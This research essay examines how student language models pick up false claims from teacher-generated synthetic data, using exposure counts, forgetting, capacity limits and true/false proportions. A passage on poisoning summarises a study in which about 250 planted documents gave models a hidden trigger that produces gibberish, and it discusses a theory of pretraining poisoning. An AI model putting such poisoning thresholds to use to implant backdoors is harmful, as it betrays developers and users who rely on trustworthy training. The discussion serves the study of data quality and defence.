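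Part of the contrast may come from the tests themselves. Reordering the answer options can change a model's choice because some models pick options in certain positions more often, and ordinary text has no options to reorder. A multiple-choice test also gives a guessing model only a few wrong answers to choose from, so its guesses match more often than they would in free text. These two effects shift the estimate of s in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is larger.

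Invented package names give some evidence of how often models repeat a false claim when the prompts vary and offer no answer options. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 prompts to each of five recent models from four companies. Each model answered each prompt once, so any repetition within a model came from different prompts. The models invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented. In the published counts, those 104 names add up to 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented packages, or 42%. They appeared an average of 26 times each, compared with 1.7 for the other names.

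A name that all five models invented must occur at least five times, so some of this difference is built into the comparison. Even so, fewer than 5% of the false names accounted for over two fifths of the false mentions. These counts measure n × s rather than s alone, because some packages suit many more programming tasks than others, and n × s is the number we need to predict exposures.

A general consistency score may not be enough to identify which claims a teacher will repeat. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) took medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed and presented the same situations in different words. Models with higher self-consistency repeated the mistakes more often, but within a single model, self-consistency on a medical concept did not predict where the model would repeat them. A developer could use a general score to compare teachers but would still have to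 test individual claims.

### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This usually reduces errors, but it can make the remaining errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. Each model's weights were the same in both modes, so differences in training couldn't explain the results.

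Each model answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% without reasoning to 49% with it. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests. It also rose among problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, so the increase wasn't just because reasoning left the harder problems unsolved.

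This chance of a match differs from s because it ignores correct answers. For a given question, s is the teacher's error rate multiplied by the share of its wrong answers that give the most common one. Without reasoning, a teacher might be wrong 60% of the time and give its most common wrong answer in 30% of those cases, so s is 0.18. With reasoning, it might be wrong 40% of the time but give that answer in half of those cases, so s is 0.20. In this example, reasoning cuts the error rate by a third but slightly increases exposure to the most common false answer.

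Those numbers are only an illustration. Althoubi tested mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and reasoning might affect recall of plain facts differently. A model can work through an algebra problem, but if it never learned a chemist's birthplace, more reasoning may only lead it to settle on a plausible guess.

### Why some errors are stable

Tan and colleagues did not determine what causes self-consistent errors, but suggested that misconceptions in the training data could be one cause. If the teacher's training data repeats a false claim many times and seldom includes the correction, the teacher learns the false answer. In an example from Ganesh and colleagues, Llama3-8B-Instruct was asked who was the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the American civil rights movement. It consistently named Rosa Parks, although Claudette Colvin had refused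 nine months earlier. The researchers think this happened because the popular version of the story is more common online. Their explanation is plausible, but they based it on web searches and did not examine the model's training data.

A teacher can also repeatedly give the same wrong answer about something it never read, if the question has a plausible default answer. Many people with surnames ending in "-kov" are Russian, so a teacher that knows nothing about a Bulgarian chemist called Petkov may say every time that he was born in Russia. His birthday has no equally strong default, so the teacher's guesses would vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did for Kalai's birthday.

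Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created profiles of 20,000 fictional people in which surnames were linked to details such as birth city or employer, and varied how often the link held. When the link was strong, models confidently gave the answer that fitted the surname, even when it was false. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people worked less well as the link grew stronger, and using larger models didn't solve the problem. The largest model in that test had only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about much larger teachers.

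To see whether real associations have a similar effect, Wang and colleagues asked larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, each question in the factual test SimpleQA ten times. They used Wikipedia to measure how closely each question's subject was associated with the model's most common answer. The more often the two appeared in the same articles, the larger that answer's share of the ten responses. Correct answers may account for part of this trend, since a subject and its correct answer also tend to appear together. Still, the trend and the controlled experiment together make defaults a convincing explanation for at least some stable errors.

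Later training may make a teacher commit to one answer even when it has learned a better one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the errors made by the instruction-tuned versions, the correct answer already had a substantial probability when the model began to answer. That proportion rose with model size, which could help explain why larger models still make stable errors. However, a teacher that samples at a temperature of 1 should sometimes give the correct answer in such cases, so s should be well below 1 for many of these errors.

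### Errors that several models share

Many training mixes contain text from more than one teacher, and a false claim's exposure count is the sum across all of them. If two teachers each write 200 passages answering the same question, and both always give the same wrong answer, that answer's exposure count after one pass is 400. If only one of them makes the mistake, the count is 200, and the other teacher may supply 200 true statements.

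On open-ended questions, most self-consistent errors seem to be specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this difference between models to help detect such errors. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, 81% of the distinct invented package names each came from only one model.

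Newer models still differ a lot. In Churilov's study, an average pair of models shared about 22% of the names that either had invented. The closest pair, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, came from different companies and shared 34%. Two models from the same company, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shared only 18%. A developer therefore can't rely on whether teachers come from the same company to judge how many mistakes they share.

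Churilov suggests two reasons why some names appear everywhere. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which several companies' models then learn from the same web pages. Models may also extend a naming pattern to packages that don't follow it. These reasons correspond to two causes described above, a misconception in the training data and a plausible default.

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) studied invented packages for the programming language Rust. Many errors involved names such as "thread", which is part of Rust's standard library but not a separate package. Pairs of models shared about 44% of these names, compared with 16% of the names of other invented packages. The 44% figure may be too high, because a Rust program that has already imported "thread" can correctly refer to it by that name alone, and the researchers may have counted such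 cases as errors when they checked names against a list.

Models' wrong answers agree much more often on multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13%. On a test of Colombian law, models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

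These results don't contradict the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Llama-3.1-70B may have answered many of Qwen's problem questions correctly. If it got a quarter of them wrong and matched Qwen's answer on 40% of those, the overlap would be 10%. Multiple-choice tests also limit the possible wrong answers, and test writers deliberately include tempting ones.

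Tempting options explain only part of the agreement. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten tests and adjusted for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs of models that wrote most similarly averaged about 0.17, compared with about 0.09 for the pairs that wrote most differently.

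For a corpus with several teachers, the 9.6% and 22% figures are probably better guides than the multiple-choice results, because teachers write open text. But the overlap in teachers' errors could grow as they improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were both wrong, even after accounting for shared developers and similar sizes. Combining two strong teachers might therefore remove many scattered errors but leave more of the repeated ones.

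## How many exposures teach a claim that nothing contradicts

In the UHU example, a student's training data contains the same false answer 240 times. Whether the student learns that answer depends on its learning curve, which gives the probability that it learns a claim after a given number of exposures. The simplest case is a claim that nothing else in the training data contradicts.

Researchers use invented facts to measure how learning depends on the number of exposures. They make up a company or a person, mix a known number of sentences about the invention into the training data, and test the model afterwards. The model can't have learned the fact anywhere else, and no true sentence contradicts it. A student model is in much the same position when its teacher model makes a mistake about an obscure subject.

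### Learning curves for invented facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on biographies of invented people with randomly chosen details such as birth date, university and employer. A model has to store such details, so the researchers could calculate how many bits it had stored. (A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, since there are 365 possibilities.) Models could store about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures.

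These figures describe how much a model can store when it is trained on more facts than it can hold. They don't mean a model learns half of its facts after 100 exposures. A model with few facts to store might learn nearly all of them by then.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful curve. The researchers tested whether a model that reads a fact in one language can recall it in another, so they had to control how often each fact occurred. They created 2,048 invented facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short texts in different styles, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, averaging about 20 tokens each. The researchers mixed these into ordinary web text and trained models with 360 million parameters on about 7.2 billion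 tokens. They tested the models with new four-choice questions.

When they used only one language, accuracy rose from 34% without any exposures to as much as 96%. It climbed steeply up to about 300 exposures and leveled off near 1,000. Since a model that knows none of the facts still scores 34%, accuracy overstates learning. A simple correction is:

share of facts learned = (accuracy − 34%) / (100% − 34%)

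An accuracy of 67% then means that the model has learned half of the facts, and 96% means 94% of them.

Gaber and colleagues describe the curve as roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in exposures adds about the same amount. A logarithmic curve that rises from 34% at no exposures to 96% at 1,000 passes through about 75% at 100 and 85% at 300. After the correction, the model would have learned about 63% of the facts at 100 exposures and 78% at 300. These values are interpolated, not measured, but they indicate roughly how gradual the "threshold" is.

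Stating the facts without seeing any options would probably take more exposures.

The wording of the exposures matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can use a fact in a new context only after training on it in varied forms, although five rewordings were enough. Synthetic corpora easily meet this condition, since many are made to restate the same material in different words.

Exposures to a claim in one language do little to teach it in another. In a model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in one language was worth only 0.9% of an exposure in the other. At that rate, 1,000 Arabic statements of a claim affect the model's answers in English about as much as 9 English statements. The value rose to only 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters. A developer with a multilingual corpus should therefore count exposures separately for each language.

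The effect of the first few exposures is the hardest part of the curve to measure and possibly the most important for the estimate. In their main experiments, Gaber and colleagues used 0, 20, 100 and 1,000 exposures, but many false claims in a synthetic corpus occur only once or twice. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 false statements. If they all repeat one claim, the student can learn at most one false claim, but if each makes a different claim and a single exposure has a 1% chance of teaching it, the student learns about ten. Scattered errors teach fewer false claims than one repeated error only if that chance is below roughly 1 in 1,000. Extending a logarithmic curve down to one exposure would put the chance at about 9%, but the curve isn't reliable that far down. Other experiments suggest that a few exposures often have almost no lasting effect.

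### Why studies of natural text give higher counts

Researchers who study real facts usually report slower learning. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimated how often facts occurred by counting the training documents that mentioned the people, places and things involved. Accuracy rose with these counts, but much more slowly than in experiments with invented facts.

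In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters, which they trained on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted every sentence that named both the subject of a fact and the answer. The models answered 26% to 33% of multiple-choice questions correctly on facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences, and 79% to 89% on facts with more.

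The lower group includes many facts with few matches or none, so its average is a poor guide to what happens at, say, 500. Christoph and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve:

chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of matching sentences, and α measures how quickly a model learns. The best model had 360 million parameters and an α of 0.12, which gives an accuracy of 12% with no matches, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. Another model of the same size reached about 96% after 1,000 exposures to invented facts. The curve is rough and probably too low for common facts, since the best model got 85% right on those with at least 1,024 matches. But the difference in learning speed is large, and much of it probably comes from the counting method.

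A sentence can name two things without stating the relation between them. "Barack Obama gave a speech in Honolulu" names Obama and his birthplace but doesn't say he was born there. If only one in five sentences that name both states the fact, 1,000 such sentences amount to 200 exposures. Counting these sentences also misses some real exposures, such as sentences that refer to Obama as "he". For well-known subjects, the overcounting is likely to be larger, because people mention them for all sorts of reasons.

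In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labeled mentions of people, places and things throughout English Wikipedia, including pronouns and nicknames, so that "the team" could count as a mention of the Buffalo Bills. They then trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on this text. Accuracy followed the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer more closely than the number that mentioned either one alone. Counting mentions of a person's name is therefore a poor way to estimate exposures to a claim about that person's employer. Even a passage that names both the person and the employer may not make the claim.

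Gottesman and colleagues also found that between one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) and another, their 1-billion-parameter model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared in only one to ten passages. This suggests that a handful of exposures can be enough, but the model may have guessed some answers from other clues, such as a person's country from their name, and may have seen the same facts earlier in training. Among models of up to 1 billion parameters, larger ones did better mainly on facts in at least 100 passages and hardly improved on rarer ones.

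A developer should compare the result of n × s × k with the curve from experiments on invented facts, because the formula counts only passages that actually make the false claim. Comparing it with a threshold of 1,000 matching sentences would make false claims look harder to learn than they are.

### Forgetting between exposures

A model can fail to retain a claim because too much other training comes between exposures. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed this in OLMo, an open model with published training data and checkpoints. They resumed training from these checkpoints and added passages about invented subjects, including a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, either identical or reworded, at intervals of 100 training steps, or about 420 million tokens.

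After every training step, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct ending of a test sentence. The probability jumped soon after each exposure and then fell back. If the next exposure came before the gain had disappeared, the probability started from a slightly higher level, so the model learned a fact through many small gains, each partly lost.

The loss followed a simple pattern:

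share of the gain lost = a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two amounts of training since the last exposure. When the researchers used reworded passages and tested the 7-billion-parameter model with new wording, *a* was between 0.20 and 0.23. The model therefore lost about a fifth of the original gain between 100 and 1,000 steps after the last exposure, and another fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

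Extending this trend gives the point at which none of the gain from an exposure is left. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that is between about 90 billion and 300 billion tokens after the last exposure, depending on the checkpoint, and for a 1-billion-parameter model, between about 20 billion and 85 billion. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap between exposures that still allows learning the "learnability threshold". This differs from the learning threshold, which is a number of exposures. If the gaps between exposures to a claim are longer than the learnability threshold, its gains never build up, however long training continues.

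Dividing the length of a training run by the interval gives the minimum number of exposures. In a run of 20 trillion tokens, 240 evenly spaced exposures are about 83 billion tokens apart, so the UHU claim would narrowly meet the strictest of the 7-billion-parameter estimates. A claim with 20 exposures would appear only once every trillion tokens, and the student would forget each exposure before the next. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, the same 20 exposures would be 50 billion tokens apart, and the gains could build up. Across the range of estimates, a 20-trillion-token run needs about 70 to 230 exposures for the student to retain anything from one to the next, and could need many more for the student to learn the claim.

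These numbers are rough, because intervals of 90 billion tokens or more are extrapolated from only about 6 billion tokens of training after the last repeated passage. Chang and colleagues warn that the true threshold may differ and probably varies between facts. The threshold also depends on the training setup. When they made each training step 16 times smaller, the estimated interval for the 7-billion-parameter model fell to between 2 billion and 8 billion tokens.

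Exposures are rarely evenly spaced, either. Twenty exposures in the last 100 billion tokens of training are 5 billion tokens apart, and the model has little time to forget them before training ends. Developers often save selected data for the end, as NVIDIA did with its question-and-answer pairs from Wikipedia. Gottesman and colleagues found that their model learned the highest share of facts in the final stretch of training. A false claim in late-stage data may therefore need far fewer exposures than one spread throughout training.

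Identical passages produced a larger immediate gain than reworded ones, but the model forgot them somewhat faster, and by the end the difference in gain had nearly disappeared. Replacing copies of a false page with rewrites is therefore unlikely to stop the student from learning the page's errors.

### Competition for limited capacity

Other text in the training data can keep a model from learning even a claim that appears regularly. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web text and varied the biographies' share of the data. They counted a fact as learned only if the model, when prompted, wrote the exact detail, such as a birth city or employer.

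Researchers trained a 70-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens of data that included 320,000 biographies. When biographies made up to 25% of the data, the model learned almost none of them, and accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. The researchers then trained the model 16 times longer with a 20% share, and it still learned almost nothing from the biographies, although each one appeared about 3,000 times.

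Gu and colleagues' explanation reconciles this result with the curve that levels off near 1,000 exposures. A model can store only a limited amount of information, and training allocates that capacity to whatever most reduces the model's average prediction error. Storing a person's employer helps only when that employer comes up, so the benefit of each stored bit is proportional to f, the fact's frequency in the training mix.

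The same capacity could also improve predictions of ordinary web text. A small model still has many common language patterns to learn, so it gains a lot from using extra capacity on web text. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns, so it gains less. The model stores the employer only when f is high enough to make that the better use of its capacity.

To turn this into a formula, the researchers used the usual finding that prediction error on web text falls as a power of model size, M. The part of the error that a larger model can remove is proportional to 1/M^α. Taking the derivative gives the benefit of a little more capacity, which is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). A fact is worth storing when its frequency exceeds that benefit, so:

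threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

More training doesn't change f, because it adds exposures to the biographies and web text in the same proportion, so the web text remains the better use of the model's capacity. In practice the transition isn't perfectly sharp. As the researchers cut the biographies' share from 80% to 40%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to the cut. Below 40% it grew much faster, and at 25% the model needed more than twice as much training as even an exponential trend predicted.

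The number of exposures can be a misleading guide to how much a model learns. When 1.28 million biographies made up 40% of the training data, a larger model, with 410 million parameters, reached 80% accuracy after about 100 exposures to each biography. When they made up 20%, with four times as much training, it learned almost nothing from about 200 exposures to each.

This also explains the difference from the experiment with facts like the celery spice. In that experiment, a claim with 1,000 exposures in 7.2 billion tokens appeared about every 7 million tokens. In the run with 3,000 exposures, each biography appeared only about every 170 million tokens, and the model was a fifth the size.

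Gu and colleagues tested the formula with 10,000 biographies that occurred at very different frequencies and together made up 1% of the data. For each model size, they looked for the frequency below which accuracy fell under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152. The predicted exponent was 1.283, based on separate measurements of how prediction error on web text fell with model size. With the measured exponent, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the threshold about 14-fold, so larger students should learn much rarer claims, whether true or false.

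They found a similar trend for real facts in Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. The rate of decline varied between model families, and page views are a crude measure, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Still, it suggests the effect isn't limited to artificial biographies.

In one attempt to help models learn more facts, researchers threw away three quarters of the biographies and repeated the rest more often. The 410-million-parameter model then learned 23.5% of the original collection, or about 94% of the biographies it still saw. A synthetic corpus that covers fewer subjects more often could likewise repeat its false claims enough times for a model to learn them.

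In the other, they added very short versions of real Wikipedia biographies, with little more than a name, birth date and occupation. The short versions totaled 30% as many tokens as the original biographies, and the overall share of biographical text stayed the same. The model learned about 20 times as many facts. Tables and question-and-answer pairs also contain more claims per token, so a model may learn a teacher's errors more easily from these formats than from long essays.

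### Whether the count or the proportion matters

Adding unrelated text to a corpus makes a false claim less frequent but may not make it harder to learn. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase by adding documents that demonstrated this behavior. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

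This result is partly consistent with the formula from Gu and colleagues, in which the threshold frequency falls slightly faster than model size grows. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, the number of exposures needed therefore stays almost constant. It would fall by only about 37% between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and an experiment with doses of 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss that change.

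But the formula doesn't explain every result. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the standard amount of text. If only the proportion mattered, the longer run would need four times as many documents as the shorter one. Since 100 documents failed in the shorter run, the longer one would have needed more than 400, yet 250 were enough. Over this fourfold range, the number of documents described the result better than their proportion of the text did.

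The trigger behavior is much easier to learn than a typical false claim, probably for two reasons. First, no ordinary text teaches the model to do anything else after the trigger phrase. Second, each added document contains 400 to 900 random tokens, so learning one simple rule improves the model's predictions hundreds of times per document, while learning a false employer or birth city improves them for only a few tokens at a time. So 250 documents is a poor estimate of the threshold for a false claim, although the result shows that a tiny share of the data can teach a model something.

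The mathematical model in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) may help explain when dilution works. In it, a learner has to learn many separate items, each from its own examples, and a small share of all the examples, ε, is bad. If each item has only a few clean examples, one bad example can outweigh them, and lowering ε reduces the number of items affected but not the damage to each. If every item has plenty of clean examples, they average out the bad ones.

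Halder and colleagues limit how much any extreme example can influence the result, and choose the limit that minimizes the damage. For one typical setting, the damage is then proportional to the square root of the fraction of bad examples, ε, when clean examples are scarce, and to ε itself when they are plentiful. Making bad examples 100 times rarer therefore cuts the damage 10-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second.

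Their theory concerns the overall loss of prediction quality, so it can't give the probability that a student adopts a particular claim. But it supports a distinction between diluting a false claim and correcting it. Adding a trillion tokens about other subjects makes a false claim about an obscure chemist rarer in the mix but adds no clean examples about the chemist. Any protection has to come from forgetting or competition for capacity, which both depend on the student and the length of training.

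### Thresholds in different settings

The table compares the main results. The spacing column gives the approximate number of training tokens per exposure, calculated from the length of each run.

| Setting | Student (parameters) | Exposures | Spacing (tokens) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies only (Allen-Zhu and Li) | various | 100 | no other text | about 1 bit stored per parameter |
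| Invented biographies only (Allen-Zhu and Li) | various | 1,000 | no other text | about 2 bits stored per parameter |
| Invented facts in web text (Gaber and colleagues) | 360 million | 300 | 24 million | end of the steepest gains |
| Invented facts in web text (Gaber and colleagues) | 360 million | 1,000 | 7 million | accuracy levels off near 96% |
| Biographies, 20% of the mix (Gu and colleagues) | 70 million | 3,000 | 170 million | almost nothing learned |
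| Biographies, 20% of the mix (Gu and colleagues) | 410 million | 200 | 640 million | almost nothing learned |
| Biographies, 40% of the mix (Gu and colleagues) | 410 million | 100 | 320 million | 80% accuracy |
| Real facts in Wikipedia (Christoph and colleagues) | 172–432 million | over 1,024 matching sentences | under 5 million | 79–89% accuracy |
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 600 million–13 billion | 250 | 24 million–1 billion | behavior learned |

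The forgetting experiments don't fit into this table because they give a maximum spacing between exposures instead of a count. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, that maximum was about 90 billion to 300 billion tokens, far longer than any spacing in the table. The two kinds of results don't necessarily conflict, because gains that last until the next exposure may still be too small for the model to learn the fact.

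No single threshold from these settings applies to a real corpus, because the number of exposures a student needs depends on its size, the length of training, the other text in the mix, whether the exposures come early or late, and how learning is tested. The interpolated curve for the 360-million-parameter model gives the UHU claim, with 240 exposures, about a 75% chance of being learned. But a larger student trained on 20 trillion tokens might keep so little from each exposure that it never learns the claim.

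A developer can measure the curve for a particular student by planting harmless invented facts in its training data. A few thousand facts, with exposure counts from 1 to 1,000, would take up a negligible part of a modern training run. Most should have low counts, because few of those facts will be learned. If a single exposure teaches a claim 0.1% of the time, planting 10,000 facts once each would yield only about ten learned facts. Those ten would be lost among thousands of lucky guesses on a four-choice test, so the developer should ask open-ended questions about details that are nearly impossible to guess.

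## When true statements compete with the false one

The 75% chance that the student learns the UHU claim assumes that nothing in its training data contradicts it. But in that example only 30% of the 400 passages name the Netherlands. If the other 280 all name Germany, two passes over the corpus give the student 240 exposures to the false answer and 560 to the true one. The outcome then also depends on the false share:

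false share = exposures to the false answer / exposures to any answer to the same question

Here 240 of the 800 exposures are false, a share of 30%. Another 1,000 true statements in human-written text would lower the false share to about 13%. If the teacher's error is self-consistent, the synthetic corpus contains no correct answers. All 800 exposures from the 400 passages are then false, and the same 1,000 human-written statements would lower the false share only to 44%.

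Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, so the simplest prediction is that a false share of 30% gives the false answer a probability of about 30%. The answers users see also depend on the decoding method. If the student samples at a temperature of 1, it will answer "the Netherlands" about three times out of ten. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will answer "Germany" every time until the false share passes one half, and "the Netherlands" every time after that.

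Models trained on contradictory facts seem to become divided between the answers. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on biographies of invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed on one detail, such as the person's university. The researchers compared these models with versions trained on only one biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, which processes text in 48 successive layers, both versions grew steadily more confident through the middle layers. In roughly the last eight, the version trained on conflicting biographies became less certain again. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

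### Training on true and false answers in fixed proportions

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, directly varied the share of training texts that gave a false answer. They further trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on short texts that answered 52 questions, such as which animal runs fastest. Each question had a true answer (the cheetah) and a plausible false one (the tiger). The texts imitated news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other styles, and 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts gave the false answer.

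At a false share of 10%, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% and 100% more than 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% for the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for the whole range from 50% upward, but the detailed results reach it only at 90%.)

These rates look lower than the false shares because many answers, typically 25–35%, matched neither option. Excluding them brings the results much closer to simple frequency matching. With a 10% false share, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% false and 64% correct answers, so 11% of the answers that matched an option were false. With a 50% false share, if about 30% of answers were false and 30% matched neither option, the figure is 43%.

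The same experiment shows why counting false exposures isn't enough. Each training step used four texts, so a run of about 11,600 steps included roughly 900 texts per question. In the run with only false texts, the 3-billion-parameter model favored the false answers by step 1,161, after training on about 90 texts per question, with odds of around 120 to 1 on average. By the end of the run with a 10% false share, the model had also trained on about 90 false texts per question, but with nearly 800 true ones, and it still clearly favored the true answers. The comparison is imperfect because the two runs were at different stages of training, but the difference is too large to ignore.

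Answers to individual questions tended to change abruptly after long stretches in which the model's preference hardly moved. A smooth average curve can therefore hide fairly sharp thresholds that differ between claims.

Applying these percentages to a full pretraining run would be a mistake. The training texts covered only the 52 tested questions, so no other material took up the models' capacity or separated one exposure from the next. Such narrow training also damaged the models. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 53% to between 37% and 41%. Churina and colleagues also trained a model only on true texts, and it lost about as much, 15 to 17 points by the later stages, though they blame the false content for the damage.

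### Why common facts shifted more

Churina and colleagues report that their models shifted further toward the false answer on concrete, common facts than on specialized or time-specific ones, even though all the questions followed the same training schedule. This finding counts against the idea that niche topics are the most vulnerable.

This is hard to check because the table of the most and least affected questions lists them only by number. The paper identifies two of them elsewhere, as the questions about the fastest animal and what hockey players hit. The answers to both are common knowledge, yet the questions fall at opposite ends of the table.

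If the pattern is real, part of it may come from the false answers. A common fact often has a familiar wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France, that the model already connects with the subject. For a specialized fact, that connection may be weaker, and the model may have to learn it from scratch. The measure could also contribute, because Churina and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of the two answers, and a model that knows little about a subject may not develop a strong preference for either.

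The experiment gave every question the same number of texts, with the same proportion of true ones. In a real training mix, common facts have far more true statements behind them than obscure ones do. The experiment removed this difference, which is the main reason to worry about niche topics in a synthetic corpus. The results don't support the idea that obscure facts are easier to overwrite when the competition is equal, and they may even show the reverse.

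### Whether the truth has an advantage at equal numbers

When true and false statements are equally common, a model that only matches frequencies should produce each equally often. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models still favor the truth. The main experiment used small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

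An 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors, but only 48.8% against the consistent false rule. Krestnikov calculated these figures as:

correct share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P for every possible false solution)

Matching the frequencies in the training data would give exactly 50%. The model therefore had a modest preference for the truth over random errors, but no preference for the truth over a consistent error. The second figure fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to receive more probability. Among problems whose true and false solutions had equal length, the share was 49.3%.

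Researchers more often use a pairwise test, which counts how often the correct solution has a higher probability than a single wrong solution. On that test the same model scored 87.4% against random errors, which makes its preference for the truth look much stronger than it is.

Suppose a problem has ten equally common wrong solutions, and a frequency-matching student assigns 50% probability to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one. The correct solution is more probable in every pairwise comparison, although half of the probability is on errors. This effect can be large. When Krestnikov trained the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, on data with two false rules instead of one, pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, while the correct share stayed at 48%.

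Splitting protects users in practice, although it is misleading as evidence that a model prefers the truth. When a teacher's wrong answers vary, a student that gives its most probable answer may well give the right one. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions in this way and got 52.8% right after training with random errors, compared with 35.5% after training with consistent ones.

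The difference between random and consistent errors is even clearer when most solutions are wrong. With 80% of the solutions wrong, the smallest model still preferred the correct solution to a random error in 64% of pairs, though this comes from a single run. When the wrong solutions all followed one rule, it preferred the correct one in only 10%. Solutions that followed a consistent false rule were preferred in 72% of pairs when they made up 60% of the solutions, and in 85% when they made up 70%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem had only one false solution, so probability was not split among several.

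Not every consistent error competed this well with the truth. In another experiment, the false rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. The correct solution received 55.6% of the probability in the 86-million-parameter model and 62.6% in the smallest one. Krestnikov has not tested an explanation, but the correct multiplications in later steps may count against the false rule, much as a chapter that repeatedly describes UHU's German headquarters might weaken the effect of one sentence that calls the company Dutch.

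The preference for truth over random errors is also less reliable than it looks from the 59.0% result. In the main experiment it appeared only at 86 million parameters. Smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they gave a lot of probability to wrong solutions that had never appeared in training. On a second mathematics dataset, the preference appeared from 12 million parameters upward. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored about 55–57% against random errors and 49–51% against errors that followed a consistent rule, but most of the runs above 500 million parameters used only two random starting points. All of these models are small by current standards.

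Mathematics may also favor the truth in a way many facts don't. A student can work out a correct solution from rules that hold across thousands of problems, but it has to memorize each random error. A chemist's birthplace follows no such rule, so the true town is no easier to learn than a false one. I therefore expect little or no advantage for the truth on isolated facts. Krestnikov's one test on ordinary prose fits this expectation. The test replaced every name in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, using the same replacement each time, so "France" always became "Japan". Models preferred the original paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs.

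### A rough estimate for mixed statements

These results suggest a simple way to adjust the learning curve when true and false statements are spread throughout training:

chance of giving the false answer ≈ chance of learning any answer × false share

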